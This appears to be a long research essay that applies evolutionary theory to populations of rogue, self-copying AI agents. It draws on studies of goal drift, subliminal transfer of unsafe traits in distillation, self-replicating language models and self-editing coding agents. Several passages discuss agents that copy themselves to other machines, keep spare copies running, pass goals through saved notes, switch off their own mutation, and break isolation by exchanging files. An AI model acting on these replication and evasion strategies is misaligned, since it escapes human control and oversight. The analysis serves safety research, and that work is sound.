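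The second term is usually negative when D is positive. As Discover Magazine's *Breeding the breeder's equation* explains, some of the variation among parents comes from sources such as the environment that offspring may not inherit, so the offspring fall back towards the population average. Suppose a parent is *x* above average and its offspring are h²*x* above average. They have lost (1 − h²)*x*. Weighted by number of copies, *x* averages D, so the second term is −(1 − h²)D. Adding the two terms leaves the breeder's equation:

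R = h²D.

R is the response, or the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. Response equals heritability times selection differential.

This shortcut assumes that offspring scores plotted against parents' scores fall along a straight line, that the average would stay the same without selection, and that nothing besides a parent's score links how many copies it makes to what those copies are like. The earlier population of two large and two small individuals breaks the second assumption. Its selection differential is 0.25 and its heritability, taking each size as a group, is two-thirds, so the breeder's equation predicts that the average will rise by about 0.17. The average doesn't change, because some offspring of large parents are small but no offspring of small parents are large. A consistent difference like this between parents and offspring can matter more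 than selection, and only the full Price equation includes it.

### A worked example

Suppose each agent in a rogue population has a disposition to copy itself, scored from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. All the agents have the same weights, so they differ only in their saved notes, which contribute a variance of 0.01, and the instructions they get from their host systems, which contribute 0.03. The instructions on one host might be to keep a service available at all times, and on another to stop when a job is done. If notes and instructions vary independently, the total variance is 0.04.

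A new copy inherits its parent's notes but gets its instructions from its new host. It keeps 0.9 of whatever advantage or disadvantage the notes gave the parent. The variance due to notes is 0.01, so the covariance between parents and offspring is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Dividing this by the total variance of 0.04 gives a heritability of 0.225. If the selection differential is 0.1, the response is 0.225 × 0.1 = 0.0225, and the average rises from 0.5 to 0.5225.

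Most of the advantage disappears because instructions account for three-quarters of the variance. Successful parents exceeded the average by 0.1, but 0.075 of that came from their hosts' instructions, which were not copied. The other 0.025 came from the notes, and copies kept nine-tenths of it.

| What a copy receives besides the weights | Covariance | Heritability | Response when D = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
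| Neither notes nor instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Notes, with coefficient 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Instructions in full, but no notes | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.075 |
| Notes and instructions in full | 0.04 | 1 | 0.1 |

The numbers are invented, but the case in the top row could happen. Agents with a strong disposition to copy themselves would leave more copies in every generation, so selection would be occurring. Yet the disposition would never become more common, because the copies would not inherit it. A selection argument about goals therefore needs evidence of both the parents' goals and the offspring's, which copying success does not provide.

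Heritability can also change while the copying method stays the same. If every host gave the same instructions, only the notes would vary, and heritability would rise to 0.9, even though agents passed on their notes no better than before. It is therefore risky to apply an estimate from one setting to another.

### Instructions and the record of past behaviour

Studies of "goal drift", in which an agent gradually departs from an assigned goal, give some idea of how much of a real agent's goal is in its instructions, how much in the rest of its context and how much in its weights. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no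 stock served both goals. For 30 simulated quarters, the agent then received emails and news stories that pushed it towards the other goal but never ordered it to change.

The drift score compares runs with and without this pressure. If an agent spent 80 per cent of its budget on suitable stocks in an ordinary run and 60 per cent under pressure, it scored 0.2. Averaged over 20 runs, agents with a plain instruction to maximise profits scored between 0.51 and 0.93, depending on the model, and agents with a plain instruction to cut emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling an agent that its assigned goal was its "one and only goal", and that it should ignore the other consideration completely, reduced drift significantly in every case. A copy that received a loose summary of its parent's instructions could therefore behave quite differently from one that received the exact words.

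Arike and colleagues also told agents to cut emissions in the long run but to pursue profits first. The longer the agents had pursued profits, the worse they were at returning to the emissions goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet never put new money in the wrong stocks in 240 runs. When the researchers replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless filler of the same length, most agents drifted much less. When they replaced only the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. They took this to mean that agents imitate the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations weren't statistically significant.

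Newer models resist this pressure far better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a similar simulation and found almost no drift over 30 quarters in models including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. In a second test, closer to reproduction, they gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and let the new model continue for ten quarters with the original instructions still in place. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash picked up the drift and generally made it worse. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

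In the worked example, the record of past behaviour was passed on with a high coefficient in Qwen3 and a coefficient near zero in GPT-5.1. The weights thus affect heritability even when every agent has the same ones, because they determine how strongly an agent's behaviour is influenced by what it receives. Heritability also depends on the setting. When agents had to order patients in an emergency-room queue, only Qwen3 kept much of the drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini.

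In a further test, a model pursued profits for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting. So if a rogue agent saved its whole context and loaded it into a copy with new instructions, whether the copy kept the old goal might depend on the model.

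Models also differ in which instructions they prioritize. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in the user's first message. The two GPT models obeyed the system prompt in every run, but the Gemini models and standard Sonnet mostly obeyed the user. Following the system prompt in this test was a poor predictor of resistance to drift, since Qwen3 followed it fairly well but resisted drift badly in other tests.

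These experiments show that an agent's weights alone are seldom enough to predict which goal it will pursue. However, people assigned the goals, the agents had only two to choose between, and none of the experiments measured a replication-seeking goal.

### Changes to the weights

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, puts a disposition into the weights, so every later copy of the file inherits it exactly. A small amount of training may be enough. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, trained a small model on two passes through 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer. Afterwards it chose deletion on more than 80 per cent of similar tasks it had not seen. The effects can also spread well beyond the training examples. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal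 Learning*, cite work by Betley and colleagues in which a model trained to write insecure code became broadly misaligned, behaving badly in areas unrelated to code.

A parent can also influence weights it doesn't copy, by writing text that another model trains on. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that this can pass on traits the text never mentions, and called the effect subliminal learning. In their best-known experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to love owls continues lists of random-looking numbers. The researchers discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then train a "student" on the rest. The student starts as the same model without the instructions. When asked for its favourite animal after training, it often names the owl.

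How often a student model inherits its teacher's preference depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues trained students on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, varying only how they were trained. After ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the student named cats 3 per cent of the time. Other students were trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small add-on. With the smallest add-on, the student named cats 87 per cent of the time.

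Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, concluded that the effect occurs only with such add-ons, and only when they are neither too small nor too large. Feng and colleagues attribute the finding about size to a flaw in the comparison, which used one step size for all add-ons even though small ones need bigger adjustments at each training step. Ordinary fine-tuning also passed the preference on strongly when it used 500,000 different number lists, so the effect is not limited to add-ons.

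Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher model that had a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that told the student it was ChatGPT. In the version with the strongest transfer, the student's answers mentioned wolves 97.9 per cent of the time under the same prompt, but only 0.9 per cent of the time under a prompt telling it that it was Qwen. A model with no such training mentioned them 8.9 per cent of the time. The persona assigned in the prompt thus determined whether the inherited preference appeared. Offspring can therefore carry a trait in their weights that an observer would miss by testing them under the wrong prompt, and two copies of the same file could seem to have inherited different traits if they were tested under different prompts.

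Goals may be harder to pass on this way than a simple trait such as a favourite animal. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) report that the standard method produced a meaningful preference in only one of four models they tried, and failed for a more complicated idea, "AI is superior to humans". *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that transfer is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, although asking the teacher broader questions can carry a trait between different models. Feng and colleagues think faint traces of meaning left in the answers explain transfer between different models. Conmy (2026) shares this view in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, which describes a simple way to study inheritance from teacher to student in openly available models.

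The experiment by Dang and colleagues is closer to what agents do. A deletion-prone teacher wrote 400 plans for harmless jobs, such as listing files, and the researchers discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "remove" or "wipe". Students trained on the remaining plans then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file. They chose a destructive action first in 35.5 per cent of trials, against 1.2 per cent for the untrained model, but the rate varied widely across the three training runs, at 59.8, 8.8 and 37.8 per cent.

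Some of that increase did not come from the teacher's trait. Students of a teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions reached 6.9 per cent, probably because they had learned to act without investigating first. In a simulation where agents could investigate before acting, this control group chose destruction first 4.9 per cent of the time, close to the untrained model's 3.2 per cent, while students of the deletion-prone teacher stayed at 24.9 per cent. That 20-point gap is good evidence of inheritance, though nobody yet knows what in the plans carried the trait.

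One of the smaller tests allows a rough estimate of heritability. It measured how often a model chose chmod first, a command that changes who may use a file. The biased teacher did so on every task, and its student did on 30 per cent of them. A control teacher never did, and its student did on 5 per cent. Treating the teachers as a population of two parents gives a parent-offspring slope of (30 − 5) / (100 − 0) = 0.25. The test had only 20 tasks, and Dang and colleagues regard it as showing that an effect exists, not how large it is. A selection argument about agents' goals would require similar measurements of many parents and their offspring.

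Dang and colleagues also trained a teacher that was destructive mainly when a certain phrase appeared. Its students inherited none of this conditional habit. The habit was fairly weak in the teacher, so the failure may mean little, but the result matters for the more elaborate goals people worry about, such as a disposition to make copies only when nobody is watching, which is also conditional. Copying the weights would pass that disposition on perfectly, whereas training a successor on filtered examples might lose it.

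### Traits that pass sideways

In the cases so far, each offspring inherits from one parent, which biologists call vertical transmission. In horizontal transmission, individuals acquire traits from others of their own generation, and in oblique transmission they acquire them from older individuals who aren't their parents. Both are common in human culture. Boudry and Friederich expect both in AI development too, and write that natural selection "loses traction" as lines of descent become tangled.

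Agents running outside human control could do the same by reading each other's notes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents which were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages and files. In the takeover experiment by Menon and colleagues, Qwen3 picked up its drift from another company's model, which shows that such material can change behaviour even when the agents' weights are unrelated. Good habits may spread too. GPT-4o mini kept to its assigned goal better when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record than from its own, although Arike and colleagues found that most such differences were not statistically significant.

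The population in which only notes pass on would respond half as much to selection if each new copy took half its notes from its parent and half from a shared archive, to which every agent of the parent's generation had contributed equally. The coefficient between parent and offspring would fall from 0.9 to 0.45, heritability from 0.225 to 0.1125 and the response from 0.0225 to 0.01125. The archive would dilute the effect of selection because it would contain as much from agents that left no copies as from those that left hundreds.

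Swapping notes among the new copies has a different effect. The notes of successful parents are already over-represented in that group, and an even exchange doesn't change the group's average. But the copies become more alike, and it becomes harder to tell from a copy's notes which parent it had, so the next round of selection has less variation to act on. In the extreme case, where every agent reads and follows one shared file, notes contribute no variance. Editing that file would change the whole population's behaviour at once, without any agent having to leave more copies than another.

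Sideways transmission can do less damage than this to a Darwinian population. Bacteria swap genes, sometimes across species, and still evolve antibiotic resistance very efficiently. A bacterium gets most of its genes from the cell that divided to produce it, and the genes it picks up elsewhere usually stay distinct instead of blending into an average. For agents, the damage depends on how much of their goal-setting material comes from outside their own line, and whether they keep it intact or merge it with what they have.

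A note that stays intact can also evolve in its own right. For example, a note that advises agents to make backup copies of themselves and to pass the advice on could spread even if every agent left exactly one copy. The disposition to copy oneself would become common, but not because some agents out-reproduced others. The notes would be the population evolving by natural selection, and the agents would copy them much as cells copy a virus.

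## Where variation comes from, and whether small changes have small effects

Selection requires differences between members of a population, and it removes those differences over time. Exact copying adds no new ones, so once one model has replaced the others in a rogue population, selection on the weights stops, however many copies the agents make. For this reason, Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, concludes that a language model that reproduces by copying its own weight file replicates but does not evolve.

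That conclusion covers only the weights. Any edit to an agent's instructions, notes or software also adds to the abundance of variation (V). Agents that fine-tune their models, merge them with others or train successors can also produce new weights. For each source, the size of the changes matters, and so does how smoothly an agent's success responds to them, which Godfrey-Smith calls continuity (C).

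### A smooth landscape and a rugged one

Biologists often picture continuity as a landscape in which neighbouring points represent slightly different individuals and height represents fitness. Suppose an agent's notes contain a setting with eight possible values. A copy usually keeps its parent's value but sometimes moves one step higher or lower. The table shows how many copies an agent leaves at each value on two invented landscapes, which contain the same eight numbers in a different order.

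| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies left, smooth landscape | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Copies left, rugged landscape | 1 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 |

On the smooth landscape, a population that starts at setting 1 can climb to setting 8 because every step is an improvement. On the rugged one, it moves to setting 2 and gets stuck, because agents at settings 1 and 3 both leave fewer copies. Agents at setting 4 would leave many more, but that setting is two steps away. A bigger change could reach it, but on a landscape this rugged, making a bigger change is close to picking a setting at random.

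Autocorrelation is a common measure of smoothness. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) defines it, in its simplest form, as the correlation between the fitness of variants one mutation apart along a random walk through the possible variants. A value near 1 means the landscape is smooth, and a value near 0 means it is rugged. The smooth landscape above scores 0.88, and the rugged one scores −0.03.

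The way variants arise determines what counts as one step. If copying errors changed the setting by a random amount each time, even the smooth landscape would be hard to climb in an orderly way. The same agent can therefore have high continuity under one source of variation and low continuity under another.

### Edits, fine-tuning, merging and retraining

The size of an edit to an agent's instructions need not match the size of its effect. In the investment-fund simulation by Arike and colleagues, a few extra words significantly reduced an agent's drift. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a method for improving prompts automatically, measures the difference between prompts by meaning rather than by number of words. It places each prompt in a space where similar texts lie close together, then estimates how quickly the correlation in accuracy fades with distance. But the estimate includes only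 prompts that were good enough to enter the pool of top performers. A small rewording that ruined a prompt would probably never appear in the data, so this method could make accuracy look less sensitive to small changes than it is.

Small errors do more damage in program code than in ordinary language, because one wrong character can stop a program from running. An agent that edits its own code on purpose usually changes much more than one character, but its edits are more likely to work than random errors because it can read the code first and test the result.

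Fine-tuning can change a model's weights by almost any amount, because weights are numbers and training adjusts them in tiny steps. Behaviour may still change abruptly, as it did when a little training made the small model used by Dang and colleagues tend to delete things.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. The change can be slight, for example if the mixture is 99% one model and 1% another. Merging tends to work best when the models descend from the same base, and an average of two models trained separately may be worse than either. Hintze cites projects in which researchers evolve populations of models by merging and mutating their weights, or evolve small add-ons to a shared model. Merging creates new combinations but also destroys variation. If every offspring is the plain average of two parents picked at random, the variance halves in each generation.

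A successor trained from scratch on its parent's output inherits none of its parent's weights. How closely it resembles the parent depends on what it has to learn and how much training it gets, so the changes can range from a single wrong letter to the loss of most of what the parent had learned.

### Language models that retrain their offspring

Hintze tested several ways for a language model to reproduce, which differ in what passes to the offspring and where variation comes from.

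| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Source of variation | Cost of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weight file | The exact weights | None | Copying a file |
| Retrain from a genome | A text | Errors in writing the text out | Training a small model |
| Mutate the weights | Slightly altered weights | Random changes to the weights | Copying a file |
| Teach a child | A text and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing, and what the child fails to learn | Days on a powerful chip |
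| Copy and fine-tune | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the training texts | One round of fine-tuning |

He did not test the last of these, and took the exact copying of weight files from earlier work by others.

In the retraining experiments, the genome is a text that the parent model writes out, one character at a time, when it receives the prompt "Let there be life!" A fixed outside program, which Hintze calls the box, then runs the text as computer code. The code builds a new model and trains it to write out the same text in response to the same prompt. Models choose each character partly by chance, so they sometimes make mistakes, which are the mutations. The box treats every genome the same way and does not correct any mistakes.

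The first genome was 1,791 characters long and built a model with about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and sampled 20 offspring in each. In the three samples, 14, 15 and 14 offspring were exact copies, and none of the others could reproduce. In one that failed, the file name "offspring.model" had become "ox.tering.model", so the box could not find the finished model. He then added 1,027 characters of comments, which computers ignore when running a program. A mutation in a comment did no harm, and it passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring and all 20 offspring of one of those.

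A change to this genome therefore either killed the offspring or made no difference. O'Connor thought an average continuity score would hide this kind of landscape. Selection can remove the dead variants, but it can't accumulate improvements because none arise.

Hintze got round this by designing a genome with more continuity. Its training settings, such as the model's size and learning rate, were the sums of 48 short lines of arithmetic. Damage to one line usually shifted a setting a little and could not break the program, because the lines were comments. He also made this ancestor a poor copier, with only 5.5 per cent of its offspring identical to it, to leave room for improvement.

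A population of 100 such models then competed. Each could use 40 trillion arithmetic operations per generation for its own training and for producing offspring, at one trillion operations per offspring. The ancestor needed 15.6 trillion for training, which left enough for 24 offspring. The box pooled all the offspring and drew 100 at random for the next generation. Models that needed fewer operations to train had more offspring in the pool, and models that copied accurately had more offspring that worked.

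Copy fidelity rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent in 16 generations. Nearly all of the rise came from two mutations that each deleted a line break, so that two lines of arithmetic ran together and no longer had any effect. One mutation made the model slightly wider, and the other made it learn faster. The ancestor had made 2 exact copies among 24 offspring. A descendant with the first mutation made 12 among 21, and one with both made 21 among 25. These small changes to the text had large effects. The population was lucky to survive long enough to benefit from them, since only 7 to 12 of its 100 members could reproduce in generations 1 to 3.

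In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents by how little compute they used for training, whether or not their offspring worked. A mutant that hardly trained its model took 99 of the 100 parent places in generation 17. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

### What happened to content that selection ignored

Hintze gave three genomes extra content and followed each for a hundred steps or more to see what a lineage keeps over a longer period. These were single lines of descent, not populations. At every step, an outside program compared some of the offspring and continued with one.

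One genome carried a controller for a simple game in which the player must catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The player's sensors have a gap between them, so it must remember what it has seen. The controller was a row of 64 letters, each setting the response to one combination of sensor readings and memory. The outside program selected offspring by their game score from those that could still reproduce. The lineage began with a score of 0.475, about as good as random play. Within 8 steps it beat 0.775, the best score possible without memory, and at step 107 it reached a perfect score.

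Two features of the design made this possible. Each letter governs only one situation, so changing a letter should usually alter the score modestly. The genome also trained its offspring to vary about 4 of the 64 letters while copying the rest of the text accurately, so most variants could still reproduce. The language model itself did little to speed up adaptation, since the controllers improved about as fast when a simple program mutated the letters instead.

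The other two genomes carried content that had no effect on which offspring the program kept. One was an abridged story about a chess-playing machine that kills its inventor. After 300 steps it had lost its title and some words, and "answer" had become "answe". Two deletions had cut it from 2,141 characters to 1,282. The other was a list of 100 questions and answers, of which 26 had changed after 300 steps. Parts of the copying machinery also decayed when selection did not protect them. In the game-playing lineage, where cost did not affect selection, a mutation at step 2 doubled the cost of a copy. At step 97 the code that varied the controller was damaged and could no longer produce three of its twelve letters.

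A rogue agent's original goal, such as keeping a website online, might be like the story or the questions in making no difference to how many copies the agent leaves. If so, faulty copying will slowly degrade the goal. At the rate the questions changed, half of them would still be intact after about 690 generations. Damage does not always destroy meaning, since the model still answered 84 questions correctly after 26 lines had changed. Nothing in the process pushes a decaying goal towards replication, so it is more likely to become garbled than to turn into a new goal.

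If copying is exact, a goal that has no effect on copying doesn't decay. An instruction in a text file can pass through a million generations unchanged, provided that agents copy the file and don't rewrite it from memory. Such a goal may even spread. In the population experiment, all 88 models still able to reproduce at the end descended from the same carrier of the two useful mutations, and whatever else was in that carrier's genome spread with them. An agent's goal could become universal in the same way if it happened to share a file with a good method for finding computers. The fact that the goal was common would then be no evidence that selection had favoured it.

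But few goals are likely to be entirely neutral. With the shorter story, every later copy took fewer resources to make, and an agent that uses computing time on a website has less left for copying itself. Selection could act against the website goal for that reason alone.

### Mutating the weights directly

In another experiment, Hintze used the model's weights as the genome. Each model wrote a program that copied the model's weight file and changed some of the numbers at random. The program also contained a controller for the falling-block game. The controller played 80 trials, and each additional trial it got right made the model 1.2 times as likely to become a parent.

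The ancestor had 10,761 weights and got half the trials right. Hintze ran 100 populations of 100 models at each of four mutation rates, for up to 5,000 generations. Mutation changed about one weight per copy at the highest rate and one weight in every 31 copies at the lowest. At every rate the surviving models improved and then stalled, at 57 to 60 per cent on average. At the highest rate most populations died out, because harmful mutations built up faster than selection could remove them.

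Twelve populations survived at that rate by switching mutation off. Their models had come to write a hash sign partway through the line that altered the weights, which turned the rest of the line into a comment and made all later copies exact. Such a model has an immediate advantage because none of its offspring die from a new mutation, but its descendants have no new variation for selection to act on. Hintze ran 80 more populations in which identical copies had a fitness of zero, and all of them died out. At the lowest mutation rate, only about 3 copies in 100 would have differed from their parents, so the rule would have given nearly all copies a fitness of zero.

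Random changes to the weights could alter any part of the text the model wrote, and 1,430 of that text's 2,030 characters were the copying program. Most mutations that had any effect therefore damaged reproduction before they could improve the game. This result comes from small networks that have to recite a program perfectly. A large model might tolerate random changes much better, since developers often store weights at lower precision, which changes nearly all of them slightly, and lose little performance.

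### Teaching a child model

The remaining experiment used a pre-trained model, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with 0.6 billion weights. Hintze first fine-tuned it to write out a genome because it was too small to compose one. The genome's code had the parent generate a large body of text, then trained a child, starting from random weights, to match the parent's predictions of each next piece of that text. The child also trained on the genome at intervals.

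After 2 billion tokens, or pieces of words, the child had recovered about a third of its parent's margin over chance on seven standard tests. For example, if guessing scored 25 per cent on a test and the parent scored 65, such a child would score about 38. The child learned the genome much sooner, and from about 1 billion tokens onwards, most of the genomes it produced for its own offspring worked and many were exact. It therefore inherited the ability to reproduce almost intact, but lacked most of the abilities that would make a rogue agent worth worrying about.

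It is unclear whether more training would close the gap. The best-fitting curve levels off at 41 per cent of the parent's margin, but a straight line fits about as well. Making one such child took about two days on a rented data-centre chip, or three on a high-end consumer graphics card.

The child lost most on texts unlike those the parent wrote unprompted, and it kept more of the facts in which the parent had the highest confidence. These changes are large, but children of the same parent may still differ little from one another. If they all lose the same knowledge, the population gets weaker and selection has no differences to act on. The experiment compared children with their parent at different amounts of training, but didn't measure how much two equally trained children differ.

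### How far these results carry over

Hintze shows that a language model can meet Lewontin's conditions, but the models that evolved had between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights and did almost nothing except copy themselves. The one real model produced a child but not an evolving population. A much larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the ancestors under his direction, so they did not arise on their own. When he asked other models for a working genome, five of nine leading models succeeded, but none of the eighteen smaller models he ran locally did. The smallest model to succeed has 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as the model in the teaching experiment. So models small enough to retrain every generation cannot yet design the copying process.

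The box also supplied the computers, ran the training and drew the next generation. That alone doesn't make the cases marginal, since a virus depends just as much on its host. But a rogue agent would have to find such a host, and the experiments didn't test whether it could. The work is a preprint by one author, and its main population result comes from a single run in which 39 models in the first generation lost their offspring because of a memory failure. Other researchers would need to repeat it before anyone could rely much on the exact figures.

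### Agents that rewrite their own code

Evidence about larger models comes from coding agents that edit the software around a fixed model. The idea goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself once it has proved the change will help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. Its system starts with one agent, which studies its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to an archive of possible parents if it can still edit code.

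After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of real software-repair tasks, up from 20 per cent for the original. The improvements were in tools and working methods, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it, or making several attempts and picking the best. These changes are large and purposeful, and they provide far more variation than exact copying does.

The landscape still looks rugged. Only 51.3 per cent of the new agents kept the basic ability to edit code. Two agents that set out to add the same feature, finer control over file editing, did it in different ways and scored 23.3 and 40.5 per cent. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their own parents. When Zhang and colleagues made the system always build on its best agent so far, it reached only 39.7 per cent, and when it always built on the latest working agent, it reached 23 per cent.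 Some of these differences may be noise, because a score based on 60 test tasks can easily be off by six points, but noise can't explain why nearly half of the new agents lost the ability to edit code.

Agents can also make better-informed edits by studying one another. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent that fails a task can compare its attempt with that of an agent from another lineage and adapt whatever worked. After 24 rounds of editing, the best agent solved 93.2 per cent of 60 programming exercises, up from 50.8 per cent. Without the comparisons between lineages, the figure was 74.6 per cent. Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for their method, but it assumes a smooth landscape, in which each feature of an agent is right or wrong regardless of the others. They acknowledge that real agent software is more complicated.

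Neither system is a good model of a rogue population, because an outside procedure chooses which agents reproduce. It judges them by programming tests, not by how many copies they can make, and discards the broken ones. In the system built by Zhang and colleagues, the agents cannot alter this procedure. The archive matters most for continuity because it keeps every working agent available as a parent indefinitely, so a lineage can get worse for a while and recover later. A rogue lineage that got worse might lose its computers to a competitor and then be unable to recover. Rogue agents could protect themselves by storing old versions of their software, but they would have to maintain and pay for that storage themselves.

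Some later systems give agents more control. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another, Live-SWE-Agent, that changes its own tools in the middle of a task. If rogue agents could do the same, they would have plenty of variation in their tools and methods.

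In the two experiments with archives, the agents all had the same goal, to get better at programming, and their edits changed how they pursued it. A rogue agent that rewrote its software to serve its present goal would have little reason to change that goal. Different goals would then have to come from other sources, such as careless summaries of instructions, fine-tuning with side effects or new orders from outside. Nobody has measured how often any of these would happen in a population of self-copying agents.

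## Restarting from weights or continuing from saved state

How an agent copies itself determines whether the copies inherit a goal it picked up while running. For example, after three server failures, the agent whose job is to keep a website online has started keeping spare copies of itself on other machines. Its notes now include a rule to have two running until the website moves to a better server. A copy that resumes from everything the parent had saved will have both the rule and the history behind it, while one that starts from the weights alone will have neither. Similarly, some plant traits survive in cuttings but disappear in seeds.

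### What a narrow start does in biology

A human body has about ten trillion cells, all of which come from one. In *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) calls this kind of bottleneck a "fresh start". Growth has to begin again, so a small mutation at the beginning can have many effects later. A mutation in an adult's skin cell affects a patch of skin at most, but the same mutation in a fertilised egg would pass to nearly every cell and might alter how the whole body forms. A change in one cell can therefore produce a large difference between individuals for selection to act on.

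A narrow start also excludes most of the variants that were competing inside the parent. Cells mutate as they divide. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith estimates about 1.8 new mutations per human cell division, so two cells that are each 40 divisions from a common ancestor would differ in about 144 places. Some mutations help a cell multiply in ways that harm the body, as in cancer. A child grows from one egg and one sperm, so it inherits very few of the variants in its parents' bodies, and its own cells start out almost identical.

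Grape growers avoid the bottleneck by planting cuttings. The growing tip of a vine shoot has three layers of cells, and Pinot meunier, a champagne grape, has a mutation in the outer layer that makes the plant smaller and its fruit ripen earlier. Pollen and seeds develop from the second layer, so a vine grown from seed would lose the mutation. A cutting includes all three layers, and growers have preserved the mixture this way for hundreds of years. A wide start can therefore pass on traits very faithfully, but it is worse at producing new individuals that differ from their parents in every cell.

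Germ–soma separation limits which parts of an organism can found the next generation. Mammals set aside their reproductive cells early in life, and no other cell can naturally produce a new animal. The separation is much weaker in oaks, where every branch makes its own acorns and a mutation at a branch's growing tip can end up in them. Where the separation is sharp, a body cell gains no lasting advantage by out-multiplying its neighbours, because its descendants die with the body. Godfrey-Smith calls such cells partly "de-Darwinized", since they still vary and reproduce but their evolution seldom has lasting effects.

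Integration is the degree to which parts depend on one another. A buffalo can leave its herd and do well elsewhere, but a liver can't leave the body. Some sea anemones are in between. They form mats in which some members reproduce and others fight rival colonies, but each member interacts only with its neighbors. Parts that can't live apart succeed or fail together, so selection can act on them as a whole.

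Godfrey-Smith meant these three dimensions for collectives, and he doubts that they are useful for cases like viruses. They therefore apply most directly to a team of agent processes that can each start new ones, and only by analogy to a single agent's weights and notes.

### How agents save and restore their state

Developers already build agents that continue from saved files, mostly so that users don't have to explain everything again each session. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a system for personal agents that combines three kinds of text whenever it calls the model. A file named SOUL.md contains the agent's role, style and lasting constraints, and stays fixed for as long as that instance exists. An index named MEMORY.md collects what the agent has learned across sessions. The remaining text describes the current project, and the agent can switch projects mid-conversation. The system keeps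 each agent's persona and memory separate from those of other agents, even when many run in the same process.

*Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model. The model has no memory between sessions, so the software around it supplies a document called the Card, which sets out Ada's values, voice, way of reasoning and relationships. The software also retrieves relevant memories and adds word-for-word samples of Ada's past replies. Every call to the model includes the same sentence about Ada's identity, word for word.

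*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tested how well agents keep an identity stored this way. The identity was written into a private file once, and the agent then had 32 conversations. Each conversation started without the text of the earlier ones but loaded the same saved files, so only changes to the files carried over. In a follow-up, the files were reset before every answer.

An agent of this kind restarts with every new session. It loads weights that contain no record of earlier sessions and files that describe who the agent is and what it has been doing. Someone can copy the agent by running the same procedure on a second machine without ending the first agent. Continuing an agent and copying it are therefore nearly the same operation, and a developer who improves an agent's memory also increases how much a copy could inherit.

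A copy that resumes in the middle of a task also needs the full context and any work in progress. The context is only text, so a model with the same weights can reread it and rebuild its parent's working state.

### Three ways to copy the website agent

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper about legal liability for AI agents, notes that anyone copying an agent can copy the weights, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. The website agent's rule about spare copies works better in some of these cases than in others.

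If the agent launches the bare weights, the new copy has neither the rule nor the instruction to look after the website. It does nothing until something prompts it, and its goal comes from whatever instructions it gets on its new host. The copy might still arrive at the same rule, since it has the same weights and could run into similar server failures. But any other copy in that position would do so too, whatever its parent's notes had said, so the rule could become common without any agent inheriting it.

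If the agent launches the weights with selected notes, the copy's behavior depends heavily on what the agent selects. Suppose it writes a 200-word handover file and shortens its rule to "keep two spare copies running", leaving out the condition about a better server and so turning a temporary precaution into a permanent goal. The copy has no other record to check the rule against, so the shorter version may shape everything it does afterward, much as an early mutation can reshape an organism. Selection can also make notes unusable. A note to follow the plan in another file is useless if the parent didn't send that file, and this will happen more often the more an agent's notes depend on one another.

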